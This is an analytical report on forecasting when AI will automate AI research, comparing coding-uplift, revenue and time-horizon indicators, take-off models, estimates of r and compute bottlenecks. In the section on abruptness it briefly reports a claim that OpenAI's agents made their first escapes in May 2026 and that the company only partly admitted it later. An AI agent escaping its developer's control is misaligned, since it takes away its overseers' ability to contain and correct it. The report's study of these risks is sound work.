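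In May 2025 Lifland made the assumption less rigid by letting the chance of superexponential growth rise with the horizon and putting a range around the 10%. The forecasters kept the same type of curve for the AI Futures Model, with a median reduction of 8% per doubling, but applied it to growth in effective compute instead of calendar time.

The result is still very sensitive to that number. In February 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa reported in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* that changing it could move AC from 2028 to 2049. Nobody can yet measure the number, so this 21-year difference is a good reason to look for another indicator.

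### Coding uplift

Coding uplift is the AI Futures Project's favourite indicator, mainly because the value that corresponds to AC is much less uncertain. Its simplest version needs three numbers: the uplift today (U₀), the doubling time (T) and the uplift at AC (U*). The forecaster subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially:

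Time until AC = T × log₂[(U* − 1) / (U₀ − 1)].

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2x, an uplift of 20x at AC, and a doubling time of 5 months for (uplift − 1). To reach AC, (uplift − 1) therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, so AC would arrive in May 2028.

The next table changes one number at a time.

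| Assumption | Months from August 2026 | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04x | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift today is 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| AC needs an uplift of 40x | 26 | October 2028 |

Doubling the required uplift adds only five months. Today's uplift matters more, and the evidence on it conflicts. METR found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x in a study of developers, but thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. An internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4x. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as roughly a lower limit and settled on 2x after weighing other evidence, including researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of 1.7x for all AI research labour.

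Self-reports are a weak basis for estimating the level of uplift. In an earlier METR trial, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported in November 2026 that users of Anthropic's best internal model felt about 12 times as productive, twice the figure staff had given a few months earlier.

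Surveys may be a better guide to the growth rate, because the doubling time is still right if staff always overstate (uplift − 1) by the same factor. In Anthropic's surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so (uplift − 1) rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo's group lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's latest model at the time was above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

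Counting code doesn't establish the level either. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa used economic models to estimate how much more research this represents. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the simplest model gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research output. This estimate changes little with how easily code can replace other work.

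The implied coding uplift, however, depends heavily on how easily code can replace other work. If code is only useful alongside plenty of other work, faster coding leads researchers to spend less time on it, so each hour must have become about 23 times as productive to produce eight times the code. If code can readily replace other work, researchers spend more time coding, and an uplift of about 5x is enough. The 23x figure exceeds the 20x that Kokotajlo associates with AC, yet Anthropic still relied on human engineers, so at least part of the eightfold increase must be misleading. Kwa notes that AI may write longer code for the same purpose, or code that people wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. His central estimate for overall researcher uplift from coding tools is about 2.5x.

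Kokotajlo got an earlier date from the full AI Futures Model than from the simple formula, even though the model's median case had an uplift of 32x at AC, which would add three to four months to the formula's result. One reason is that AI increasingly speeds up its own development in the model, so effective compute grows faster than the past trend. The model also has (uplift − 1) doubling more quickly as AC approaches.

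In a simplified case, AI does a share *f* of the coding almost instantly and humans do the rest. Uplift is then 1 / (1 − *f*), so it is 2x when AI does half and 20x when it does 95%. If *f* follows a logistic curve that levels off at exactly 100%, (uplift − 1) grows exponentially as the logarithm of effective compute rises, as the simple model assumes. But AI would then never quite take over all the coding. The full model avoids this by setting the curve's ceiling above 100% (105% by default, according to Kwa) and capping *f* at 100%. With that ceiling and the same starting rate, the simplified calculation gives about 18 months instead of 21.

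The uplift method also assumes that the last doublings are easier, but this causes less error here because the target is only about four doublings away. By November, Lifland and colleagues had moved their forecasts earlier in response to new evidence about Anthropic.

### Revenue

Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, and it shows what customers will pay for AI's work. The AI Futures Project uses the leading AI model developer's annualised revenue, excluding chip makers such as Nvidia. It relates revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. It then guesses how much revenue a company would have when it reached AC.

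Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, and in August 2026 the index was rising by about 15 points a year. Relating revenue to capability instead of time lets the forecast respond to changes in the pace of progress. If data centre construction slows, the index rises more slowly and so does projected revenue. If AI speeds up research, both rise faster.

Straight extrapolation would give tenfold revenue growth a year, but the forecasters expected a slowdown and used medians of fivefold to sevenfold. At sixfold growth, a company needs about 15 months if its revenue must rise tenfold before AC, and about 31 months if it must rise a hundredfold. A large error in the required revenue therefore shifts the date only moderately, as with uplift.

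Revenue is a less direct measure of coding ability. A company can raise revenue without building a better model, by using more of its computing power to serve customers or by charging more for each unit of computation. It could also keep its best coding AI for its own researchers, in which case revenue would lag behind the milestone.

### A simpler model

Kwa wanted a model that people could understand and that did not depend on time horizons. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, while his has 8. It combines two relationships:

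- **Research improves software.** Software efficiency *S* improves at the rate (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β), where *L* is human labour, *C* is computing power and *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Humans concentrate on the tasks that remain, so their labour goes further as *f* rises. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power, and a higher β means that improvements get harder to find more quickly.
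- **Better software automates research.** The share *f* follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute, *C* × *S*. It approaches 100% but never reaches it.

Kwa deliberately made the model conservative. It leaves out superexponential growth in time horizons, complete automation and any separate boost from superhuman research taste. In the model, AI also cannot make up for a shortage of human work on one task by doing more of another. His range for January 2026 was 25–50% of research tasks automated, which corresponds to an uplift of 1.33x to 2x.

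The median simulation reached 99% automation of AI research in 2032. By 2035, most simulations had research output at 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. Kwa concluded that AI could become extremely powerful by the mid-2030s even without the features that make progress so fast in the AI Futures Model.

In Kwa's model, software efficiency initially grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows thirteenfold. At the middle of his range for how quickly capability turns into automation, (uplift − 1) doubles about every nine months. Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time is close to the fast end of Kwa's range. Kwa's milestone is also stricter, because 99% automation means an uplift of about 100x, and he applies it to all AI research, not only coding. At nine months per doubling, going from 20x to 100x takes almost two years.

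Kwa's date depends most on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much extra capability each step in automation takes. Setting just one of these near the slow end of its range still gives dates before 2036, so a later date requires both to be near the slow end. On this basis, he argued that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

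"Hits a wall" is a large exception. In Kwa's example, growth in computing power and staff slows around 2030, and companies find no architectural breakthroughs or useful new ways to spend their resources. Many people who expect later dates expect something like that. Kwa also built the model in about 15 hours, set most parameters by educated guess, and could not test it on earlier years because AI automated very little research before 2025. Because he based it on the AI Futures Model, its result is good evidence that a date in the early 2030s doesn't depend on superexponential horizons, but weaker evidence that the structure the two models share is right.

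### Agreement among the indicators

Kokotajlo's three methods gave nearly the same date for AC. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results first, and he took the agreement as a reason to be slightly more confident.

Agreement among the three methods would be strong evidence if their errors were independent. If each method has a typical error of 12 months, the average of three with independent errors has a typical error of about 7 months. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, the average's typical error is about 11 months, which is little better than using one method.

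The correlation is probably high. Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three methods, and someone who already expects AC around 2028 may find a required horizon or revenue plausible partly because it fits that expectation. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledged that they could have been biased in this way without noticing. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs.

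Agreement is easier to reach because a wide range of thresholds is defensible. If horizons double every four months, making the horizon required for AC eight times as long delays the date by a year. Lifland's range in 2025 was wide enough to allow several such changes.

The three methods also share a model, with the same assumptions about future computing power, human labour and AI's contribution to research, so an error in one of these would move every date in the same direction. The indicators respond to the same events too. A much better coding model would probably raise horizons, uplift and revenue together, which helps to confirm that AI has improved but is little evidence of how much further it must go.

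Kokotajlo also compared actual progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. He saw this as further convergence, but he had co-written the scenario, so it too reflects his earlier judgements.

A better test would have different people choose the thresholds separately, before anyone calculated a date. If they agreed, one person's expectations would be a less likely explanation, although they could all still be wrong if the model they shared was flawed. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in August, widened his forecast to allow for the remaining uncertainty. His version of the model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but he thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

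## Estimating the time from the trigger to later stages

Forecasters have estimated the time from the trigger to later stages in two ways. For *AI 2027*, they estimated how long humans alone would take to get from each stage to the next, then divided that time by the speed-up from AI. The AI Futures Model instead simulates a loop in which AI improves the research that improves AI. Under either method, the estimate depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than new improvements become harder to find.

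### Human research time divided by the speed-up

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the human-only times by imagining a company that has, for example, a superhuman coder (SC) but may not use it for research or add staff or chips. They estimated that AI would speed up research 5x at SC, 25x at superhuman AI researcher (SAR), 250x at superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and 2,000x at artificial superintelligence (ASI).

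The speed-up grows while the company crosses each gap, so dividing by the starting figure gives too long a wait and dividing by the final figure gives too short a one. The forecasters assumed exponential growth between the two. If a gap takes H human-only years, and the speed-up rises from a to b by the same percentage with each human-year of progress, the calendar time is

H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a).

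With H = 10, a = 5 and b = 25, this is 10 × 0.16 / 1.61, or about one year. Dividing H by 5 would give two years, and dividing it by 25 would give about five months.

The table applies the formula to the median inputs from *AI 2027* and compares the results with the medians from the forecasters' simulation.

| Gap | Human-only time (80% range) | Speed-up | Formula | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
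| SC to SAR | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of no gap | 5x to 25x | 4.8 months | 3.6 months |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25x to 250x | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250x to 2,000x | 1.9 months | 1.9 months |

In total, research that would take humans 118 years takes about ten months. In the published dates, ASI comes 13 months after SC, because the waits are skewed and adding their medians doesn't give the median of the total.

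The first gap contains only 3% of the human-only work but takes almost half the calendar time, so the forecast is sensitive to the modest speed-up at the start. If a superhuman coder sped up research 2x instead of 5x, the first gap would take nearly nine months. Doubling the human-only time for the last gap, from 95 years to 190, would add only two months, provided the enormous speed-ups happen.

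Professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch expected slower progress. Their combined medians were about 6.6 months from SC to SAR and a year from SAR to SIAR.

### Where the durations and speed-ups came from

For the first gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered what a superhuman coder might lack. If it needed only new training environments, they guessed humans would take about two years to build them. If those environments also needed much more computing power, or if the missing skill required a scientific advance such as learning from less data, they guessed about five years. They combined these cases into a median of four years.

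They calculated the 19 years from an assumption about diminishing returns. If it takes 10 years of research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and 5 more to match its best, total research grows by a factor of 1.5 between the two. A SIAR is twice as far beyond the best researcher as the best is beyond the median, so the forecasters applied that factor twice. Total research must then grow from 15 years to 15 × 1.5² ≈ 34, which takes 19 more years. If the step from median to best took 10 years instead of 5, the same calculation would give 60 years.

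The forecasters assumed that getting from SIAR to ASI would take an advance one and a half times as large as the one from SAR to SIAR. Uncertainty compounds at each step, so the range for the last gap ran from 2.4 years to a million years. They thought the upper end was probably too high.

The speed-ups are guesses too. For SC, the forecasters multiplied estimates for several separate benefits, such as running smaller experiments and catching bugs before they waste computing power, and rounded the result down from 5.8x to 5x. The same technique gave 417x for SAR. They rejected that as too high and relied instead on two estimates of 26x and 24x, based partly on surveys. The failure at SAR is also a reason to distrust the technique at SC, and the forecasters acknowledged that it suggested a lower number for SC.

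The forecasters began their 26x estimate by assuming that every researcher works 30 times as fast. Because the company has no more chips than before, each researcher has only a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of work. The forecasters guessed from informal polls that this would cut progress to about 22% of what it would otherwise be, leaving a speed-up of about 7x. They multiplied by 3 for having many more researchers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best, then roughly halved the result because copies of one AI would share the same blind spots.

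The higher figures are based on a survey of eight current or former staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median estimate was that a company whose researchers all had the best researcher's taste would progress 3.25 times as fast as one where everyone had median taste. A SIAR is two such steps above the best human, and 3.25² is about 10, so the forecasters raised the multiplier from 25x to 250x. They guessed another factor of eight for ASI. Four-fifths of the human-only work comes after SIAR, so most of the projected research happens at speeds extrapolated from these eight people's estimates.

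The simulation also treated the speed-ups as exact, although the forecasters' 90% range for the 26x estimate ran from 8x to 139x. The published ranges for take-off therefore leave out a large source of uncertainty. The forecast also assumed that the company gets no more computing power during take-off, which probably biases it towards slower progress.

### The objection from Amdahl's law

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the parts of a process that stay slow limit how much the whole can speed up. As with coding uplift, even if AI does its share of the work instantly, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1 divided by the share that stays at human speed. A 250x speed-up therefore requires less than 0.4% of the original work to stay at human speed, and a 2,000x speed-up requires less than 0.05%.

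*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a 2025 blog post, applies this to the take-off forecast. AI research includes running experiments, collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety. Some of these activities will be harder to automate than others, and the post argues that a 2,000x speed-up requires that none of them lag.

The forecast had already answered a simpler version of the objection. Kokotajlo and Lifland pointed out that AI can improve the work as well as speed it up. Even if coding takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up, AI could more than double progress by choosing much better experiments. The blogger replied that progress is not simply the number of experiments multiplied by their quality, and that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire late.

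Another commenter persuaded the blogger by pointing out that the 25x speed-up applies only once an AI can do the whole job of the best human researcher. If 10% of that job still needs a human, the company hasn't reached SAR. The blogger agreed that the Amdahl argument had mostly depended on misunderstanding the milestones.

This settles the objection to the speed-ups but makes the human-only times harder to defend. If SAR includes every awkward task in AI research, the four years from SC to SAR must be enough to automate all of them. The blogger suspected that the remaining problem was in these human-only times, especially for the earlier stages. Kokotajlo and Lifland's cases describe broad kinds of missing skill but don't list a researcher's tasks or give the time needed to automate each one.

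The milestones also cover only labour. An AI that can do everything a researcher does still has to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. One commenter told the blogger that this was the stronger argument against a fast take-off. A billion fast copies of the best mathematicians might well speed up pure mathematics a thousandfold, because it hardly needs computing power, but AI research depends on experiments.

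### Simulating the feedback

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model includes the computing power used for experiments as a constraint. This made the estimated arrival of the superhuman coder about a year later, and it also changes the model's forecast of what happens afterwards.

After AC, further gains in coding help less and less because the company has a limited number of chips for running experiments. Progress depends increasingly on research taste.

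The length of the phase from AC to SAR depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is when AC arrives, and how quickly that taste improves. If it is already close to that of the best researchers, the phase could be very short.

After SAR, humans no longer limit the research, and the loop runs as follows:

1. AI chooses experiments and learns from the results.
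2. The results improve the company's software, which raises effective compute.
3. AI trained with more effective compute has better taste.
4. Better taste makes the next experiments more valuable, but the remaining improvements are also harder to find.

The forecasters ask what the ratio of each doubling time of the research speed-up to the previous one would be if only taste improved. They call this ratio b. If b is below 1, doublings keep getting faster, which they call a taste-only singularity. If b is above 1, doublings slow down unless the company gets more chips or some other help.

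The *AI 2027* forecast used a b of about 0.7, while the median case of the new model uses 1.2. If the first doubling takes three months, five doublings take about eight months at 0.7 and 22 months at 1.2. The forecasters attribute most of the change to a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. They previously inferred that pace from their guesses about human-only time, but now estimate it from how quickly AI has moved through the range of human ability on various measures.

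In 38% of simulations b is below 1, and in 17% it is below 0.7. The results range from a take-off lasting months to one that stalls until the company can add much more computing power. Because the model includes growth in computing power, a value of b slightly above 1 delays superintelligence but doesn't prevent it.

The model also links the date of the trigger to the speed of what follows. Among simulations that reach SC in 2027, 35% have a b below the *AI 2027* value, twice the overall share. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this link was right, because companies will have far more chips if the trigger comes late.

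Lifland's model gave a 26% chance of going from AC to ASI within a year and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% before using them, because he thought that AI would also speed up chip production and the wider economy, which the model leaves out, and that a company with abundant AI labour would switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

### When each doubling comes faster than the last

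Economists studying the same feedback usually summarise it with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Software efficiency here means how much useful AI work a company gets from a given amount of computing power.

In the simplest case, AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and doubling software efficiency lets those chips do twice as much research.

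Suppose r is 2. Doubling the total research done so far would double efficiency twice, so a single doubling of efficiency requires total research to grow by a factor of √2, or 1.41. The next doubling requires another factor of 1.41, which means 1.41 times as much new research as the previous one. But the AI workforce is now twice as productive, so the work takes 1.41 / 2 = 0.71 times as long. For any r,

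length of next doubling / length of last doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2.

When r is 1, the research needed and the workforce both double each time, so progress continues at a steady exponential rate. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the workforce grows faster than the research needed, and slows down if r is below 1, because the workforce grows more slowly.

The next table assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

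| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000x) | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 6 years | Never |
| 1 | The same | 2.5 years | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 19 months | 27 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 10 months | 10 months |
| 4 | 0.59 times as long | 7 months | 7 months |

Whether r is above or below 1 determines the long-run outcome but matters much less at first. Three doublings take 11 months when r is 0.8 and 8 months when r is 1.2. For forecasting the first eightfold improvement, the length of the first doubling matters more than whether r is above or below 1.

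When r is 2, efficiency becomes infinite after about 10 months. This can't happen in practice, because the tenth doubling would have to take four days and the twentieth three hours, and a company can't design, train and test a new AI system in three hours.

Ord (2026) analyzes this constraint mathematically in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He calls the time needed to go once around the loop the generation time. Standard growth equations leave it out because they treat improvement as continuous, but an AI must finish making an improvement before it can benefit from it. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so growth cannot become infinite by a fixed date.

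Progress can still be extremely fast with a minimum time per round. Suppose each round doubles efficiency and takes at least a month, which prevents efficiency from becoming infinite in a finite time. With r = 2, the first four doublings still take nearly eight months, and each later doubling takes one month. A thousandfold improvement then takes 14 months instead of 10.

In the path Ord thinks most plausible, progress accelerates as AI takes over more of the loop and shortens it, settles into fast exponential growth when the loop can't get much shorter, and finally levels off. This could happen well below the limits of intelligence, for example because companies lack training data for some skills. He suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times.

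Ord also uses r, but for the exponent in an equation relating the rate of improvement to the current level of ability. In the simplest case, an r of 2 as defined above corresponds to an r of 1.5 in his notation. The difference is easy to miss because both versions have their threshold at 1.

### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. If efficiency and research input both triple every year, r is 1.

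Tom Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022, and he lowered it to 1.2 in later work with Thomas Houlden. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares that figure with his own and with estimates by Erdil and colleagues and by Ho and Whitfill, which draw on data from different kinds of AI. Nine economists used a round figure of 1 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

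| Source | Central estimate | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | About 4 | Not given | Guesses about human-only research time |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Computer vision |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Computer vision |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Mainly the cost of running language models |
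| Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | Not given | AI software and research spending |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Computer chess |

Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure is the outlier. They derived it from their guess that going from a median to a top AI researcher would take five years. If they had guessed ten years, the same calculation would give 2.3.

Kokotajlo and Lifland argued for a high figure. Most researchers measure how much less computing power new methods need to match old results. Measuring how much more computing power the old methods would need to match new results might give a vastly larger number. Similarly, no amount of extra practice would let Magnus Carlsen beat the best chess programs. Davidson doubled his estimate to allow for new abilities of this kind, but Kokotajlo and Lifland considered that too little.

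Their argument shows that r can be too low when researchers measure only savings, but not by how much. Ord describes models based on efficiency as models of a "labour explosion" and treats them as something like a lower bound, since AI could also use its research to become more intelligent. When they rebuilt their forecast around the growth of research taste, taste alone no longer produced accelerating doublings in their median case. A b of 1.2 corresponds to an r of about 0.8 in the simple case, although the two quantities measure different things.

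Erdil and Barnett, two researchers associated with the institute Epoch, argued the opposite. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that the two think r is probably near or below 1 once experiments and data are taken into account, and that even if r starts higher, it will soon fall, so software efficiency will improve less than tenfold. If so, the ten doublings in the table above would never happen on a fixed number of chips.

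### The effect of limited computing power

The simple case assumes that doubling AI labour doubles research. If research also needs experiments and the number of chips is fixed, doubling labour achieves less. Suppose labour and experiment compute contribute equally, so that research output is proportional to √(labour × compute). Doubling labour alone then raises output by only 41%, and r must exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. In the table, only Kokotajlo and Lifland's central estimate reaches that threshold.

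The problem is worse if AI labour cannot readily replace experiments. Economists measure how readily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute and zero when it can't at all. The square-root formula has an elasticity of 1. If labour and compute again start with equal weight, unlimited AI labour can raise research output at most 16-fold when the elasticity is 0.8, and at most twofold when it is 0.5.

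Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative cost of staff and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. According to Tadepalli, the estimates range from no substitution to fairly easy substitution. The evidence is so weak that a forecaster can defend anything from a twofold limit to no limit.

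The effect of labour alone is hard to estimate from historical data because companies increased staff and chips together. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If software improved because of the extra chips, an analyst who divides the rate of software improvement by the growth in staff will overestimate what AI labour could achieve without more chips.

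Some evidence suggests that the chips mattered a great deal. Tadepalli reports a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of about 2,700 came from changes that help more at larger scales, and only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. If that pattern continued, software would improve much more slowly once computing power stopped growing.

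Kokotajlo and Lifland respond that AIs could make up for a shortage of chips with better research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments. An AI that chooses experiments ten times as well needs a tenth as many chips for the same progress. They believe that taste can rise more than a thousandfold above the best humans, because the differences between researchers are large and show no sign of levelling off at the top. A gain that large would overcome almost any shortage of chips, but the evidence for it comes from people's opinions of human researchers, and nobody has measured how much better an experiment can be than the one the best human would choose.

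### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to specify exactly how labour, chips and AI combine. They break the feedback into three links and multiply their strengths:

- The return to research is how much software efficiency improves for each percentage increase in research effort. This is r, which they set at 1.
- The return to efficiency is how much AI's capability improves when software becomes more efficient. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
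- The return to capability is how much more productive AI research becomes when the index rises by one point.

Progress accelerates without additional staff or chips if the product exceeds 1. With their values for the first two factors, this requires research productivity to rise by at least 15% for each point on the index.

Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that research productivity has risen only about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. A doubling of software efficiency adds 4.5 points, which at that rate makes research about 50% more productive, but sustaining an acceleration would require a 100% increase. They conclude that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself, though AI's effect on research productivity had been getting stronger.

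Another estimate they cite would reverse this conclusion. They assume that software efficiency triples each year, but the other estimate is that it grows tenfold. That would raise the return to research from 1 to 2.1 and lower the required gain to about 7% per point, below their 9%. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months, and counting that would lower the return to research again.

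In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists describe the calculation as a first draft and the effect of capability on research as the most uncertain link. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% also comes largely from engineers' reports of their own productivity, which METR's trials have shown to be unreliable.

Tadepalli asks whether the feedback could eventually sustain itself, and he distinguishes two kinds of improvement. Greater capability lets AI do a larger share of research tasks. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more work on tasks that AI can already do. He argues that a company needs both:

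- If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans hold everything up.
- If only capability improves, the company spreads the same AI labour over more and more tasks.

Each kind of improvement has its own version of r, and progress accelerates indefinitely only if both exceed 1. He estimates 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, the second from METR's time horizons. For the capability estimate, he assumes the lengths of research tasks follow the same pattern as METR's longer tasks, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans. He then counts only the 46% of horizon growth that another study attributes to better software.

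Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the inputs to cover the range of published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. Its growth rate is the most important unknown, since his sources put it anywhere from 9% to more than threefold a year. Using only the source with the lowest estimate would cut the efficiency return from 1.07 to about 0.1.

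His capability estimate is less reliable than it looks because it assumes that tasks needing judgement become automatable at the same rate as the software tasks METR can score. METR found models much weaker at one such task, designing useful evaluations. If AI remains unable to do even a small group of essential tasks, human work on them will eventually limit progress, regardless of the average trend.

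Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for r is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' current shortfall. People still do much of the research today, so doubling software efficiency falls well short of doubling research. If AI did nearly all the research and experiments weren't a constraint, doubling efficiency would double research, and only r would matter. Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, close to Tadepalli's estimate. They differ on how directly to measure progress toward that point. Tadepalli extrapolates the automation of tasks, while Cunningham and colleagues wait for evidence of automation's effect on research.

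The larger conflict is with the AI Futures Project. Tadepalli's model omits experiment compute, the main factor slowing progress in the AI Futures Model, and AI with better research taste than any human, the main factor speeding it up. Better data on efficiency would resolve much of the uncertainty in his simulations but would reveal little about either factor.

### From AI research to everything else

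Closing the last gap, from superintelligent AI research to superintelligence in general, requires extending an AI's ability from AI research to all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that this would take about half as much progress as going from SAR to SIAR, because many of the skills would carry over.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI could rapidly get better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, but improve slowly at work where success is hard to judge or training data are scarce. AI research would then accelerate without a similar acceleration in the economy.

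They also expect growth spurts within AI research. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's computing needs to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. An observer might see very rapid progress for a few months and wrongly assume the same pace for the later milestones.

Amdahl's law applies again here in a way that the definition of SAR doesn't cover, because some of what the last gap requires may not be AI research. Suppose 2 of the 95 human-only years are spent waiting for real-world results, such as those of medical trials or business decisions, which faster research cannot speed up. The other 93 years still shrink to less than two months, but the gap now takes more than two years.

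## Representing a trigger that could arrive abruptly

Forecasters who extend a trend to estimate when the trigger will arrive assume that progress until then is reasonably smooth. Those who doubt this often say that the trigger could arrive "abruptly", but they use the word for four different things, which leave different amounts of warning.

### Four kinds of abruptness

A capability jump happens when a new method makes AI much better all at once. The jump can't be predicted by extrapolating the old trend, which reflects only the old methods. After the jump, extrapolation is useful again, but only from the new level and perhaps with a new slope.

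A threshold effect happens when steady improvement in AI causes a jump in its usefulness. Suppose a piece of research takes 100 steps and any error ruins it. An AI that gets 4% of steps wrong will succeed about 2% of the time. If its error rate halves three times, to 0.5%, it will succeed 61% of the time. Someone tracking the error rate would notice nothing unusual, even though a count of finished research would show a useless AI becoming useful. A forecaster who knows the required error rate can extrapolate to it and get plenty of warning, but the required level is usually the main unknown, as it was when Lifland and Jurkovic chose time horizons that differed by a factor of 80.

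Anthropic's Claude Mythos may be an example. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos on trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Yet Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Anthropic "stumbled upon" hacking ability in Mythos that matched a nation-state's.

Progress that is gradual inside a company can also look abrupt to outsiders, who learn of it late. Yudkowsky and colleagues date the first escapes of OpenAI's agents to May 2026 and the company's partial admission to the end of July. The website Globaia reports that METR's November assessment of Anthropic drew partly on unreleased models. Late disclosure matters most when stages are short. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 simulation put 3.6 months between a superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher. If the company took three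 months to disclose the coder, outsiders would have less than three weeks before the superhuman researcher arrived. A forecaster can correct for the usual delay by shifting the public trend earlier, but the correction fails if progress inside the company has sped up since the last disclosure.

Finally, feedback can compress the later stages even if the trigger arrives on a smooth trend. How much it compresses them depends on *r* and on the supply of chips. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, described a strong version of this compression as something like ten years of progress in six months. He gave it a 10–20% chance of happening within three years, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* summarises another limit proposed by Phil Trammell, which is that even millions of automated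 researchers might struggle to divide up their work and recombine the results.

These kinds of abruptness can occur together. A new method could start the feedback inside a company that tells nobody.

### A rate instead of a date

The simplest way to represent a capability jump is with a hazard rate. Suppose a forecaster thinks that some new method could automate AI research but has no idea how close anyone is to finding it. The forecaster gives it a 15% chance of arriving in any year, if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after *t* years is 0.85ᵗ, so the median wait is

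ln(0.5) / ln(0.85) ≈ 4.3 years.

If two years pass uneventfully, the median wait is still 4.3 years. The median date has moved two years later, although the forecaster has not changed their mind about anything. A constant hazard gives a rate and no approaching date. The likeliest year of arrival is always the next one, because arrival in any later year also requires the method not to arrive sooner. (A forecaster who is unsure of the rate should also lower it as quiet years pass.)

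On a gradual path, the hazard rises as the threshold nears. Suppose the forecaster instead follows an indicator that should reach the trigger in 4.3 years, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of one year. The median wait today is still 4.3 years, but after two uneventful years it falls to 2.3 years.

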